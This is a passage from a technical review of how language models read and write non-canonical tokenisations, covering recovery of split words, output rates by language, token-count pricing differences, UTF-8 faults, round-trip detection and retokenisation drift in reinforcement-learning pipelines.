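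In Llama's late layers, most words are decodable, yet removing them hardly changes the answers, presumably because the model has already moved the information it needs to other positions. This would explain why the best score at any layer predicts robustness so poorly, since it includes words that become decodable too late to affect the answer.

### Blocking attention within a word

Yang and colleagues' second intervention targeted the process that rebuilds the words. In each attention head, they set the scores between characters of the same canonical token to minus infinity before the softmax, so that these characters could not attend to one another. They left attention between different words unchanged. Accuracy fell sharply when the masking began in the early layers and much less when it began later. Masking only in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in every model and on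 every benchmark.

In one example, the team split the prompt "What is the capital of France?" into single characters and blocked attention only among the characters of "France".

| Next token | Probability, normal run | Probability, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9998 | 0.18 |
| Rome | under 0.00001 | 0.17 |
| Berlin | under 0.00001 | 0.12 |
| Madrid | under 0.00001 | 0.07 |

The model still answered with a city, so it had processed the rest of the question, but it had retained little information about which country the question named. Its ten most probable answers also included Toronto and Frankfurt, which are not national capitals.

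This is more specific evidence than the removal experiment, though it too lacks a control. The formula blocks attention between every pair of positions within the token, including from each character to itself, so it disturbs more than the exchange between characters. A block of the same size across a word boundary would show how much damage comes from losing any nearby attention. Busigin and Pinter made a similar comparison for words split into two pieces and found a much larger effect within words than between them.

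The blocking results therefore support the idea that early attention gathers the pieces of a word, and extend it from isolated words to whole prompts. The claim that the model then depends on a vector resembling the canonical token's embedding is less certain, because it rests mainly on the removal experiment.

### How far the final state moves

Jain and colleagues did not look for particular words. They measured the total effect of a retokenised prompt on the hidden state at its last token, from which the model predicts the start of its answer. Write h⁰ for that state at some layer with the canonical prompt and h^μ for the state with retokenisation number μ. The displacement is

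x^μ = h^μ − h⁰.

For S retokenisations of a prompt and states with D components, they computed two summaries at each layer:

mean displacement = ‖x̄‖, where x̄ = (1/S) Σ_μ x^μ,

variance = Σ_μ ‖x^μ − x̄‖² / ((D − 1)S).

The mean displacement measures the shift that the retokenised prompts share, and the variance measures how much they differ from one another. Suppose the states have two components and two retokenisations produce displacements of (3, 1) and (1, −1). The average is (2, 0), so the mean displacement is 2. The deviations from the average are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose squares sum to 4, so the variance is 4/(1 × 2) = 2. If the retokenisations pushed the state in unrelated directions, the mean displacement would approach zero as their number grew, but the variance would not.

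Jain and colleagues tracked both measures through the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, using programming problems from HumanEval in which each canonical token had a 50% chance of a new split. Both measures shrank considerably but did not reach zero, except that the mean displacement grew at layer 32, the last layer they measured. Prompts with typos, which they tokenised canonically, showed the same pattern, so neither trend is specific to tokenisation.

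The growth in the last layer may say more about scale than about tokenisation. According to Jain and colleagues, layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by a normalisation step, which rescales the state to a standard length and multiplies each component by a learned weight. Their measures are absolute distances, so they depend on the length of the state. An invented example shows how the two layers can move in opposite directions:

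| Stage of training | Length of state | Displacement | Displacement after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Late | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |

The displacement falls before the rescaling and rises after it. Something similar may have happened in OLMo-2, or the learned weights may have grown. Another possibility is that the last state determines the first token of an answer, so prompts that lead to different answers need different final states. Without a measurement of the displacement relative to the state's length, the shrinkage in the earlier layers is weak evidence that the model learned to treat different tokenisations alike.

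Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They scaled both states to length one before taking the distance between them:

d = ‖ h/‖h‖ − h⁰/‖h⁰‖ ‖.

The cosine distance between two internal states is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Researchers measured it for the 1,000 most common English words, with 50 random tokenisations of each, in the base version of Llama-3.2-1B. They then fine-tuned the model on puzzles about the letters in words. Fine-tuning on randomly tokenised puzzles reduced the distances, especially in the deeper layers, but fine-tuning on canonically tokenised puzzles did not.

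*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in pretraining between two much smaller models, each with 50 million parameters. Representations of different tokenisations of a word grew closer from layer to layer in the model trained on text with random splits, but not in the one trained only on canonical text. The recovery that Yang and colleagues found in models at least 30 times larger suggests that scale helps, although the two groups measured different things.

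Li and colleagues also compared the directions of hidden states before and after their program rewrites, which changed both the text and its tokens. They concluded that the middle layers represent meaning best.

### From a different state to a different answer

A difference in the hidden states may disappear before the model writes anything. To test this, Jain and colleagues sampled many tokenisations of the same prompt and ran the model once on each with greedy decoding, a method they call retokenisation sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so any variation in the answers has to come from the tokenisation of the prompt. They retokenised only the text of the task and kept the chat template's markers canonical.

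They scored it by the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a problem were correct, that chance is

pass(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, for example, three attempts chosen at random include a correct one with a probability of 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The study used 151 tokenisations per problem, including the canonical one. For comparison, it generated answers to the canonical prompt with temperature sampling, which picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities.

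In the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B, the success rate rose with the number of tokenisations on all four benchmarks, so some differences between tokenisations do affect the output. Temperature sampling still did better on three of the benchmarks. Its lead was largest on HumanEval and smaller on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and a version of those problems that asks for a Python function instead of a number. Finer splits also made failure more likely on HumanEval.

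Retokenisation did better only on MMLU, where the result means little. MMLU questions have four options, so ten random guesses include the right letter 94% of the time. Retokenisation would therefore look useful under this scoring rule even if it only randomised the model's choice. Jain and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the small number of possible answers.

*Generating output diversity from prompt re-tokenization* (Jain, Day and Can), an earlier version of the study, reports that retokenisation makes easy problems slightly harder but lets the model solve some that temperature sampling would "never" get right. "Never" is too strong for a finite sample. If temperature sampling solved a problem 1% of the time, 151 attempts would all fail about 22% of the time. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a few such misses would be unsurprising.

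A follow-up on five HumanEval problems gives better evidence that particular tokenisations have an effect. Jain and colleagues retokenised each problem in 256 ways, and only 20 of these retokenisations, across all five problems, led to a correct program. Starting from those 20, they merged tokens one pair at a time in the tokeniser's own order and kept each merge only if the model still solved the problem. This produced 459 more successful tokenisations for three of the problems and none for the other two. At least for some prompts, then, the model can keep succeeding through a series of small changes to the tokenisation. None of these series reached the canonical tokenisation, so a return to it doesn't explain the successes.

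Jain and colleagues also compared the structure of the programs that the model wrote. They parsed each program into a syntax tree, replaced its names and values with standard ones, and listed the small subtrees it contained. The distance between two programs with subtree collections A and B is

d(A, B) = 1 − 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Two programs with 10 and 14 subtrees, 6 of them shared, are thus 0.5 apart. With failed programs included, retokenisation gave more varied programs than temperature sampling on most problems. Among correct programs, the variety was similar. Programs from different methods were also about as far apart as programs from the same method. Retokenisation therefore seems to lead the model to much the same range of solutions as temperature sampling, but it uses more prompt tokens because non-canonical prompts are longer. For a fixed number of prompt tokens, temperature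 sampling solved the most problems.

Random samples also understate how sensitive a model can be to tokenisation. Steger and colleagues' canonically fine-tuned Llama answered 94.0% of the letter puzzles correctly with canonical prompts and 64.2% with random tokenisations. When the team searched for the tokenisation that most favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 6.1%. A version fine-tuned on random tokenisations still scored 69.6% under the same kind of search. Canonical training therefore makes a model only partly invariant to tokenisation, even when average performance looks good, and further training on random tokenisations can strengthen that invariance considerably.

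### Gradual learning and a sudden change in behaviour

During pretraining, OLMo-2-7B gradually got better at using a retokenised passage to predict a canonically tokenised copy of it, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that fluent replies to prompts split into single characters appeared mainly with instruction tuning. These results are compatible because mistakes have different consequences in the two tests.

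In the copying test, one poor prediction does not affect the next, but in a free reply the model continues from its own output, so mistakes can accumulate. If each token had an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, a 100-token reply would be free of mistakes 0.6% of the time; at 99.9%, this would rise to 90%. A modest improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden improvement in the finished reply.

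Zheng and colleagues found in ablations that fluent replies depended on training with separate prompts and responses, so accumulated mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model seems to get much of its ability to read the text from pretraining, while instruction tuning changes how it responds.

OLMo-2-7B's results on retokenised HumanEval prompts also improved sharply after instruction tuning. Training on preferences between answers then brought further gains, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Jain and colleagues conclude that invariance emerges mainly from training after pretraining. That conclusion may be too strong, because results with canonical prompts improved at the same stages.

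The jump also does not require the hidden states for different tokenisations to become more alike. Steger and colleagues' canonical fine-tuning left the distances between these states unchanged, but the training covered only letter puzzles, and the distances were measured on isolated words in a small model. Jain and colleagues report hidden-state displacement only for pretraining. It is therefore still unknown whether instruction tuning brings the states for canonical and retokenised prompts closer together or mainly changes the output the model produces from them.

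## When do models write non-canonical tokens themselves?

Models sometimes write "keyboard" as the tokens "key" and "board", although the canonical tokenisation never splits the word that way. Training makes such a split improbable, but softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a small chance of a non-canonical continuation remains at every step.

These chances add up over a long output, because later tokens cannot make a non-canonical sequence canonical again. For BPE, this follows from Vieira and colleagues' result on neighbouring pairs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, proved that the same is true for WordPiece and for Unigram, a tokeniser that picks the sequence whose tokens have the highest combined probability. If each step carries an independent 0.05% risk of making the output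 non-canonical, 1.5% of 30-token outputs and 39% of 1,000-token outputs will be non-canonical.

### The probability of a text

A model assigns probabilities to token sequences, so the probability that it writes a text x is a sum over every sequence v that spells x:

p(x) = Σ_v p(v), where p(v) = p(v₁) × p(v₂ | v₁) × p(v₃ | v₁, v₂) × …

Suppose a model gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.73 and "key" 0.27, as in the toy model used earlier, and gives "board" a probability of 0.01 after "key". Ignoring finer splits, the word has two tokenisations:

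| Tokenisation | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| keyboard | 0.73 | 99.6% |
| key, board | 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.0027 | 0.4% |
| Total | 0.7327 | 100% |

The model starts with "key" in 27% of cases, but nearly always continues with something other than "board", as in a sentence about door keys, so the split is rare. If p(board | key) were 0.5, the split would account for about 16% of the total.

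The canonical share shrinks as the text gets longer, even if the model's accuracy at each word stays the same. If the model makes each choice independently, the fully canonical sequence has about 96% of the text's probability in a text with ten words like this one. With a hundred such words, it has about 69%, though it is still far more probable than any other single sequence.

### Why the sum is hard to compute

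Counting a text's tokenisations is easy, because one can add up the ways of reaching each position. This method doesn't work for adding up their probabilities, because the probability of the next token can depend on how the preceding text was tokenised. A model that has written "c", "a" and one that has written "ca" are at the same point in "cat", but may give "t" different probabilities. Each tokenisation therefore needs its own calculation, and the number of tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

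Geh and colleagues showed that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Deciding whether any tokenisation of a text exceeds a given probability is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Summing the probabilities of all the text's tokenisations is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such problem.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a tokenisation problem. Solving the puzzle means setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", holds. For n variables, the text is n copies of "abc" followed by one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary allows two ways to split each "abc", [a, bc] for true and [ab, c] for false. The model in the proof gives each "d" a high probability if the earlier splits satisfy its clause and a much lower one if they don't. A tokenisation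 of the text can therefore exceed a certain probability only if the puzzle has a solution. Because this model was designed for the proof, the result doesn't show that the problem is hard for a real model and ordinary text.

Geh and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling. They ran a model along a given text, blocked every token that didn't match the text at that point, and rescaled the remaining probabilities. The estimate is the average of p(v)/q(v) over the samples, where q(v) is the probability of drawing tokenisation v this way.

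The procedure draws the single token "keyboard" with probability 0.73, and that sample contributes 0.73/0.73 = 1. It draws "key" with probability 0.27 and then has to continue with "board", so that sample contributes 0.0027/0.27 = 0.01. Over many samples, the average approaches 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.7327, the correct total. With only three samples, there is a 2% chance that all are the split form, which gives an estimate of 0.01. Geh and colleagues likewise found that estimates far from the canonical probability came from sets of samples that included no canonical tokenisation.

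### When the canonical form is not the most probable

They tested Gemma-2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba-130M, a small model that doesn't use the transformer architecture. They searched for tokenisations more probable than the canonical one, dropping each partial tokenisation once its probability fell below the canonical value. On an English sentence that they lengthened word by word, the search always returned the canonical tokenisation. But the search had a one-hour limit and quickly became too slow as the text grew, so this is good evidence only for short strings. For longer texts they used sampling to estimate the total probability across all tokenisations, and the estimate was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability. However, sampling can easily miss a rare tokenisation that holds a large share of the total.

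They also found exceptions, including these two:

| Text | Canonical tokenisation | Share | Alternative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " tongueless" | three tokens, the last two "uel", "ess" | 47.4% | " tongue", "less" | 51.8% |
| "Hypnopaturist" | "Hyp", "nop", "atu", "rist" | 0.04% | "Hyp", "no", "patu", "rist" | 99.48% |

The figures for Gemma are shares of the text's total probability, so they don't show how often the model writes these strings. To write " tongueless" canonically, Gemma has to start with a fragment of "tongue" instead of the token for the whole word. The word " tongueless" is rare, so the model has probably had little training on the canonical sequence. It has had far more on "less" as an ending for other nouns, which makes " tongue", "less" a natural guess.

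"Hypnopaturist" is an invented word, and the model's preference probably arises because it has to choose tokens from left to right. After "Hyp", "no" is a sensible next token for a word like "hypnotist". The sequence becomes non-canonical only when "patu" follows, because the tokeniser would have split that text differently. To stay canonical, the model would have had to predict the "p" and choose "nop" instead of "no".

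When Geh and colleagues let the models generate text freely, the share of canonical outputs fell as the outputs grew longer. Most of the non-canonical outputs were not English, and many were code or text in languages that rely on Unicode characters. This is compatible with their other tests, where the canonical form dominated, because those tests used ordinary English. The probability that an output is canonical is an average over everything a model generates, including strange words, code and languages it handles poorly.

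They also tried using non-canonical tokenisations to answer multiple-choice questions. The usual method compares the probabilities of the answers' canonical tokens. They compared the estimated sums instead, after tuning the number of samples on separate questions. Accuracy rose in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.2 to 5.7 points, and fell by 0.8 points in the ninth. With 1,000 questions per benchmark, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so several of the gains could be noise. The gains also appeared before the estimates had converged, so they don't come from knowing the text's probability more accurately.

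### Rates by language and task

Chatzi and colleagues measured non-canonical output in instruction-tuned models doing everyday tasks. They gave the models Wikipedia passages of 30 to 300 characters to translate from English, correct for typos or rephrase. For each task and language, they ran 100 prompts 100 times each, changing only the random seed. The table gives the percentage of non-canonical outputs, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Qwen2.5-7B.

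| Output language | Translation | Spell checking | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5, 8.6 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| French | 3.5, 8.6 | 11.8, 18.4 | 2.2, 3.7 |
| Portuguese | 3.9, 10.0 | 11.9, 16.8 | 2.2, 3.0 |
| German | 6.1, 17.6 | 10.4, 19.0 | 5.7, 4.9 |
| Swahili | 18.6, 37.2 | 17.4, 19.4 | 10.3, 18.0 |
| Turkish | 27.6, 44.4 | 26.8, 33.4 | 17.0, 17.0 |

English has the lowest rate in both tasks that include it, and Turkish and Swahili have the highest rates throughout. One likely reason is that the models were trained on less text in these languages, so they have learned less precisely which token sequences are canonical. Turkish also builds long words by adding endings to a stem, which gives a model many chances to produce a sensible piece that the tokeniser would not have used, as with "less" after " tongue".

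Part of the gap may come from length. A sentence takes more tokens in Turkish or Swahili than in English, so a model with the same risk per token would produce more non-canonical outputs in those languages. Chatzi and colleagues give rates per output, which combine length and risk per token.

The rate of non-canonical output also depends on the task. In English, correcting typos produced it at least ten times as often as rephrasing did. To create the typos, the team randomly replaced about 10% of lowercase letters, which would have broken many words into unfamiliar pieces. A model that copies the undamaged pieces and fixes the rest can easily spell the word correctly but in non-canonical tokens. For example, if "keyboard" became "keybpard", the model might copy "key" and then write "board".

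On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the rates for German were 22.3% in Llama and 29.4% in Qwen, higher than in any of the three tasks above. For English they were 4.2% and 0.7%. Language and length don't fully explain the rates, because Qwen's rate for French was only 0.6% on these problems, compared with 18.4% for spell checking.

All these rates come from sampling at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, so they should make non-canonical sequences rarer. If the model were choosing between only two tokens, one with a 1% probability, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce that probability to about 0.01%. Greedy decoding would still produce a non-canonical sequence wherever the model ranks the wrong token first.

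The study covers only languages in Latin script because, according to Chatzi and colleagues, a token in most other scripts often covers at most one character, which leaves few or no alternative tokenisations. This is not true of every vocabulary. Ghosh and Jyothi found that vocabularies like Gemma's allow a vast number of tokenisations for a sentence in Kannada.

### The same text at two prices

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so how an answer is tokenised affects its price. In one of Chatzi and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-7B translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German. Two of its answers had identical text, but one had 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model had split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the second answer would cost 7.7% more.

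They call this tokenisation multiplicity. To measure it, they counted how often two outputs with the same prompt and the same text had different numbers of tokens. They used token counts because some providers don't disclose the tokens themselves. In German, the open Llama and Qwen models showed multiplicity regularly in all three tasks. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku showed it in at least one task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed none, although it wrote a few non-canonical outputs (less than 1%).

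Comparing lengths misses non-canonical tokenisations that have as many tokens as the canonical one. Both tokenisations of "Hypnopaturist", for example, have four tokens. The figures for models that hide their tokens are therefore lower bounds.

When the lengths differed, the longest version of a German text cost up to 15% more than the shortest. The effect on an average bill is much smaller. For example, if 17.6% of outputs cost 7.7% extra, the total would rise by about 1.4%. Non-canonical output can also be cheaper, since " tongue", "less" has one token fewer than the canonical form of the same word.

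Chatzi and colleagues found that once a model writes a word in a non-canonical form, it tends to reuse that form. They had GPT-4o-mini translate English passages of 1,000 to 3,000 characters into German and looked at words that first appeared in a non-canonical form and then appeared again. In 88% of cases, every later occurrence had the same non-canonical form. In 10%, all the later occurrences were canonical, and in 2% they were mixed. A word that takes one extra token the first time will therefore usually take one extra token every time, so these differences in token count may not cancel out over a long text.

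### Do larger models slip less often?

The evidence on whether larger models write fewer non-canonical tokens is thin and partly informal. In one set of informal tests from 2026, 0% to 5% of the tokens that models wrote were non-canonical, depending on the context, with a rate close to zero for English prompts. This rate fell clearly with model size within families and more weakly across them. Other informal tests from the same year found no such decline, with Qwen3-30B as a counterexample.

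The first set of tests counted tokens, while the second counted whole outputs, which are non-canonical if they contain even one slip. Suppose a small model slips on 0.4% of tokens and writes 100-token answers, while a larger one slips on 0.2% of tokens and writes 300-token answers. If slips are independent, 33% of the small model's answers and 45% of the larger model's will be non-canonical, even though the larger model slips half as often per token.

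If models repeat their own non-canonical forms, slips are not independent. They cluster in fewer outputs, so a rate per token doesn't translate directly into a rate per output. Reporting both rates on the same prompts, with output length fixed, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the way slips are counted.

A third way of counting gives even larger numbers. Chatzi and colleagues report that at least 7% of Turkish and Swahili prompts led GPT-5-mini to write the same text with different numbers of tokens. They count a prompt if this happens anywhere among its 100 outputs. If all 100 outputs had the same text, a non-canonical tokenisation in about 0.07% of outputs would be enough to produce the 7% figure. That figure therefore can't be compared with the Turkish rates of 17% to 44% for Llama and Qwen, which count outputs.

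The proprietary models in the study generally showed less multiplicity than the two open models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Size could explain this, but the proprietary models' developers have not published the models' sizes and may also have trained them on more text in other languages.

### Canonical answers to non-canonical prompts

These findings seem to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' report that models consistently answered in canonical tokens even when the prompt was non-canonical. They describe models as very unlikely to produce other tokenisations but give no rate. Nearly all of their benchmarks were in English, where most of the rates above are low. Even if 5% of English answers contained a non-canonical tokenisation, almost every answer a researcher read would be canonical.

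Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, divided the number of tokens in each English answer by the number in the canonical tokenisation of the same text, and averaged this ratio over each benchmark. For unmodified versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B, Falcon3-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, the average was 1.00 on all three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, physical common sense and science.

A model with a ratio of 1.00 can still produce occasional non-canonical tokens. Chatzi and colleagues found them in 4.2% of the same Llama model's answers to English mathematics problems. If each of those answers had 150 tokens, including one surplus token, the average ratio across all answers would be 1.0003, which rounds to 1.00. The ratio also doesn't detect non-canonical sequences that are the same length as the canonical one, and shorter sequences can offset longer ones in the average.

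The canonical answers also fit how models process split words. The early layers often combine a word's pieces into a state close to the whole word's, and Gong and colleagues found that such a state favours the word's single token. A model that has combined "key" and "board" into "keyboard" will therefore tend to write [keyboard].

Conversely, a model can answer a canonical prompt with non-canonical tokens. In another informal test from 2026, Llama-3.2-1B was told to write the word "key" immediately followed by the word "board". It wrote "keyboard" eight times, always as the two tokens "key" and "board". It also split "lighthouse" and "overflow" all six times it wrote each, but it did not always split "download" or "inside". Each word in the instruction had its own token, and the model apparently wrote one after the other without treating the result as a new word. These are small numbers from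 one small model, but they suggest that a model's tokens depend more on the units it is trying to write than on how the prompt was tokenised.

GPT-4o-mini's repeated non-canonical words suggest that a non-canonical form in the context makes another one more likely, which is harder to reconcile with canonical answers. One difference is that the repeated words are in the model's own answer, whereas Zheng and colleagues changed the user's prompt. They found that instruction tuning trains a model to answer in fluent text whatever the style of the prompt. It does not similarly train the model to change its own style halfway through an answer, and attention heads that copy token by token could reproduce the earlier pieces.

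The repetition could also have a simpler cause than copying. If a model prefers a non-canonical tokenisation of a German word, it will probably choose it every time. However, one of Chatzi and colleagues' examples suggests copying. In two similar translations of the same passage, GPT-4o-mini tokenised "Stabsoffiziere" (staff officers) canonically throughout one and non-canonically throughout the other. A preference for one tokenisation would not produce this pattern unless small differences in the surrounding text changed the preference. One could test for copying directly by replacing the first occurrence of such a word with its canonical tokens, leaving the text unchanged, and letting the model continue.

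Base models are a separate case because they answer single-character prompts with garbled text. Zheng and colleagues' spelling scores don't show whether these models wrote canonical tokenisations, since a misspelled string has a canonical tokenisation too.

Models rarely write non-canonical token pairs, which causes a problem when a user's text stops in the middle of a word. If the prompt ends with "key" and the user wants "keyboard", the model gives "board" a very low probability, because it has learned that the two tokens don't form that word. Zheng and colleagues note that this remains a serious failure in leading models. They also mention a partial remedy in DeepSeek-V3, whose training randomly split some tokens that combine several punctuation marks. Because DeepSeek-V3 was trained on some non-canonical sequences, not all non-canonical output from current models departs from their training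 data.

### Bytes that don't form a character

Some token sequences don't spell any text. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which represents each character with one to four bytes and allows only certain combinations of bytes. Most current vocabularies include single bytes and other fragments of characters. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) proved in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that any vocabulary with such fragments allows a model to produce invalid UTF-8, because a fragment on its own is already invalid.

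One of their examples starts with the Sanskrit letter अ, encoded as the bytes E0 A4 85 (two hexadecimal digits per byte). OpenAI's cl100k_base tokeniser splits it into two tokens, "E0 A4" and "85". After the first token, only a byte between 80 and BF can complete a character. If the model instead writes a token that begins with a space (byte 20), the first two bytes don't form a character, and most software shows the replacement character, �, in their place.

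Invalid UTF-8 is a different fault from non-canonical tokenisation, where the text is correct and only the tokens are unusual. It can also occur without any mistake by the model. If a length limit stops the output after "E0 A4", the model may have been writing the canonical tokens for अ, but the truncated output is invalid. The theorem shows that softmax models with these vocabularies can always produce such output, but not how often they do.

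Software can also corrupt valid output. Many applications display an answer while the model is still writing it, and the simplest way is to decode each token as it arrives. Decoded separately, "E0 A4" and "85" each become a replacement character, so the user sees �� instead of अ. Firestone and colleagues proved that decoding the pieces and joining the results does not always give the same text as decoding the whole sequence. They traced bugs in four programs for running language models (Hugging Face's TGI, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang) to this difference.

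## How can unusual token use be detected?

Anyone who has the token IDs a model emitted can apply the round-trip test, which decodes the IDs, encodes the resulting text, and compares the two sequences. *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the word "HAVING" as an example. The post is by the team behind Microsoft's training framework Agent Lightning and appears on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

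| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens the model emitted | "H", "AVING" |
| Decoded text | HAVING |
| Text encoded again | "HAV", "ING" |

The text is the same but the IDs differ, so the emitted sequence is non-canonical.

Chatzi and colleagues note that, with a BPE tokeniser, checking each new token together with the one before it is enough to tell whether an output is canonical. A monitor can therefore run the test while the model is writing and identify the step at which the output stops being canonical.

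Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, ran the test on 24,576 answers to addition and school mathematics problems from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They found 219 non-canonical answers (0.9%), which differed from their canonical tokenisation in 274 places. In 201 of these places, the encoder merged tokens that the model had emitted separately. In 65 it moved a boundary, as with "HAVING", and in 8 it split a token. Some providers disclose only token counts, which would not reveal the 65 moved boundaries, almost a quarter of the total.

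A mismatch can have causes other than the model choosing an unusual tokenisation. Dong and Qin excluded three answers that the length limit had cut off in the middle of a character, and three more in which the model had spelled out the name of a control marker in ordinary tokens, which the encoder then turned into the marker.

Joining text from different sources can also cause false alarms. In solutions where a calculator supplied some of the numbers, the "=" at the end of the model's part merged with a minus sign or decimal point at the start of the calculator's result at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Testing each stretch of model output separately avoids this.

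Looking for neighbouring tokens that a single vocabulary entry could replace is an unreliable way to detect non-canonical tokenisation, because BPE doesn't always join two tokens when the vocabulary contains their combination. On Dong and Qin's data, this check flagged 1,135 answers, of which only 168 were non-canonical, and missed 51 of the 219 non-canonical answers.

### What a text log leaves out

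The round-trip test needs the original token IDs, which many interfaces discard. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* describes a typical request, in which the server turns the conversation into one string, encodes it, runs the model, decodes the new IDs and parses the text into a reply. The caller receives only the reply. Encoding that text again always gives the canonical tokenisation, so a test that starts from saved text will pass regardless of which tokens the model emitted.

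Returning and storing the token IDs makes it possible to detect unusual token use. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's server has had an option to return the IDs of both the prompt and the answer. Safety training may carry over only partly to unusual tokenisations, so the IDs can help explain a model's behaviour even when the text looks ordinary.

### Retokenisation drift in reinforcement learning

Developers of training software had a more immediate reason to keep the token IDs. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. If the trainer receives only the text and encodes it again, it may update the model on tokens the model never produced, a problem engineers call retokenisation drift.

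The toy model gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.73 and "key" 0.27. If it writes "key" then "board" and earns a reward, the correct update makes "key" more probable at this point and "board" more probable after "key". If the trainer re-encodes the text as the single token "keyboard", the update makes "keyboard" more probable and "key" less probable, which penalises the choice that led to the reward.

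One changed token ID also alters the context of every position after it, as *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of training a model to carry out long tasks on the command line. The trainer then calculates the probabilities of the later tokens in a context that the model didn't have when it wrote them.

The vLLM post gives three causes of drift:

- **Several tokenisations for one text.** The model emits "H", "AVING" and the trainer encodes "HAV", "ING".
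- **Rewritten tool calls.** When a model asks to use a tool, software parses the request and later writes it out again, often with different spacing. It may even repair invalid syntax, which removes the model's mistake from the training data.
- **Different chat templates.** The programs that generate and train on a conversation may format it differently.

Only the first of these is strictly a problem of non-canonical tokens, because the other two usually change the text as well. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying a chat template preserved the text in two of six conversations, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. Comparing the texts before comparing the token IDs therefore helps to identify the cause. If the texts match but the IDs don't, the difference lies in the tokenisation.

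Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) sums up the solution in one rule: "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The software can decode the model's output to find out which tool to run, but it adds the original token IDs to the training record and encodes only the text that the tool returns. *ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026) describe training systems that follow the same rule.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how splicing saved IDs into a conversation can introduce a new error. Suppose a model writes "H", "AVING" in its first reply. The agent software sends the text back with the next request, and the server encodes it as "HAV", "ING", so the model reads those tokens before writing its second reply. If the trainer puts "H", "AVING" back into the second prompt, it evaluates the second reply in the wrong context. A complete log needs the prompt IDs and the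 output IDs of every call, because the tokens a model writes may differ from those it later reads.

Saved IDs don't help when the software deliberately changes the history, for example by replacing earlier steps with a summary. Hugging Face works around this by treating everything up to the last such change as a fixed prompt and training only on the tokens after it. This keeps the training correct but can discard most of a long task.

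Software that stores the right IDs may still not report non-canonical output. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes a training system, Miles, that compares its stored tokens with a fresh encoding of the conversation. The check is meant to find formatting errors and treats different tokenisations of the same text as harmless, so it deliberately accepts "Hel", "lo" in place of "Hello". Non-canonical output can therefore pass the check.

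### How much the drift matters for training

The vLLM post says that drift makes training unstable, but it gives no measurements. Dong and Qin measured how far a change of tokenisation moves a training update. Starting from the same version of a model, they computed one update on a batch of eight answers, one on the same answers with some tokens split, and one on a different batch. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was learning to add three-digit numbers, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did.

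That is a large effect, but the experiment split far more tokens than re-encoding normally changes. In the audit, re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of tokens in any setting, and it mostly merged tokens instead of splitting them.

Dong and Qin also trained 18 pairs of models on school mathematics. In each pair, one model was trained on the original tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their planned analysis excluded two pairs and found a clearer lead of 2.9 points, but they warn that the exclusion rule favoured the original tokens.

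Retokenisation alone probably has little effect on final accuracy at the rates found in the audit. Rewritten tool calls and mismatched templates could do more damage, but these experiments did not measure their effect on training. The *T1* project reports that the average difference between the probabilities computed during generation and during training fell from 0.021 to 0.013 when it trained on the exact token IDs. It also corrected another source of mismatch at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the IDs alone.

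### Analysing positions that never existed

Researchers often study a model's hidden states by encoding a saved transcript, running the model on it and applying a probe or the logit lens at each position. If the original output used a non-canonical tokenisation, some of these positions did not exist in the original run.

An extreme example comes from an informal 2026 experiment with a very small model, which had two layers and hidden states of 16 components. The model was trained to add numbers written backwards, so 57 + 68 = 125 became "750+860=521". It could do the addition with one digit per token but not with three.

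| | Tokens, including start and end markers | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | start, 7, 5, 0, +, 8, 6, 0, =, 5, 2, 1, end | 13 |
| Re-encoded transcript | start, 750, +, 860, =, 521, end | 7 |

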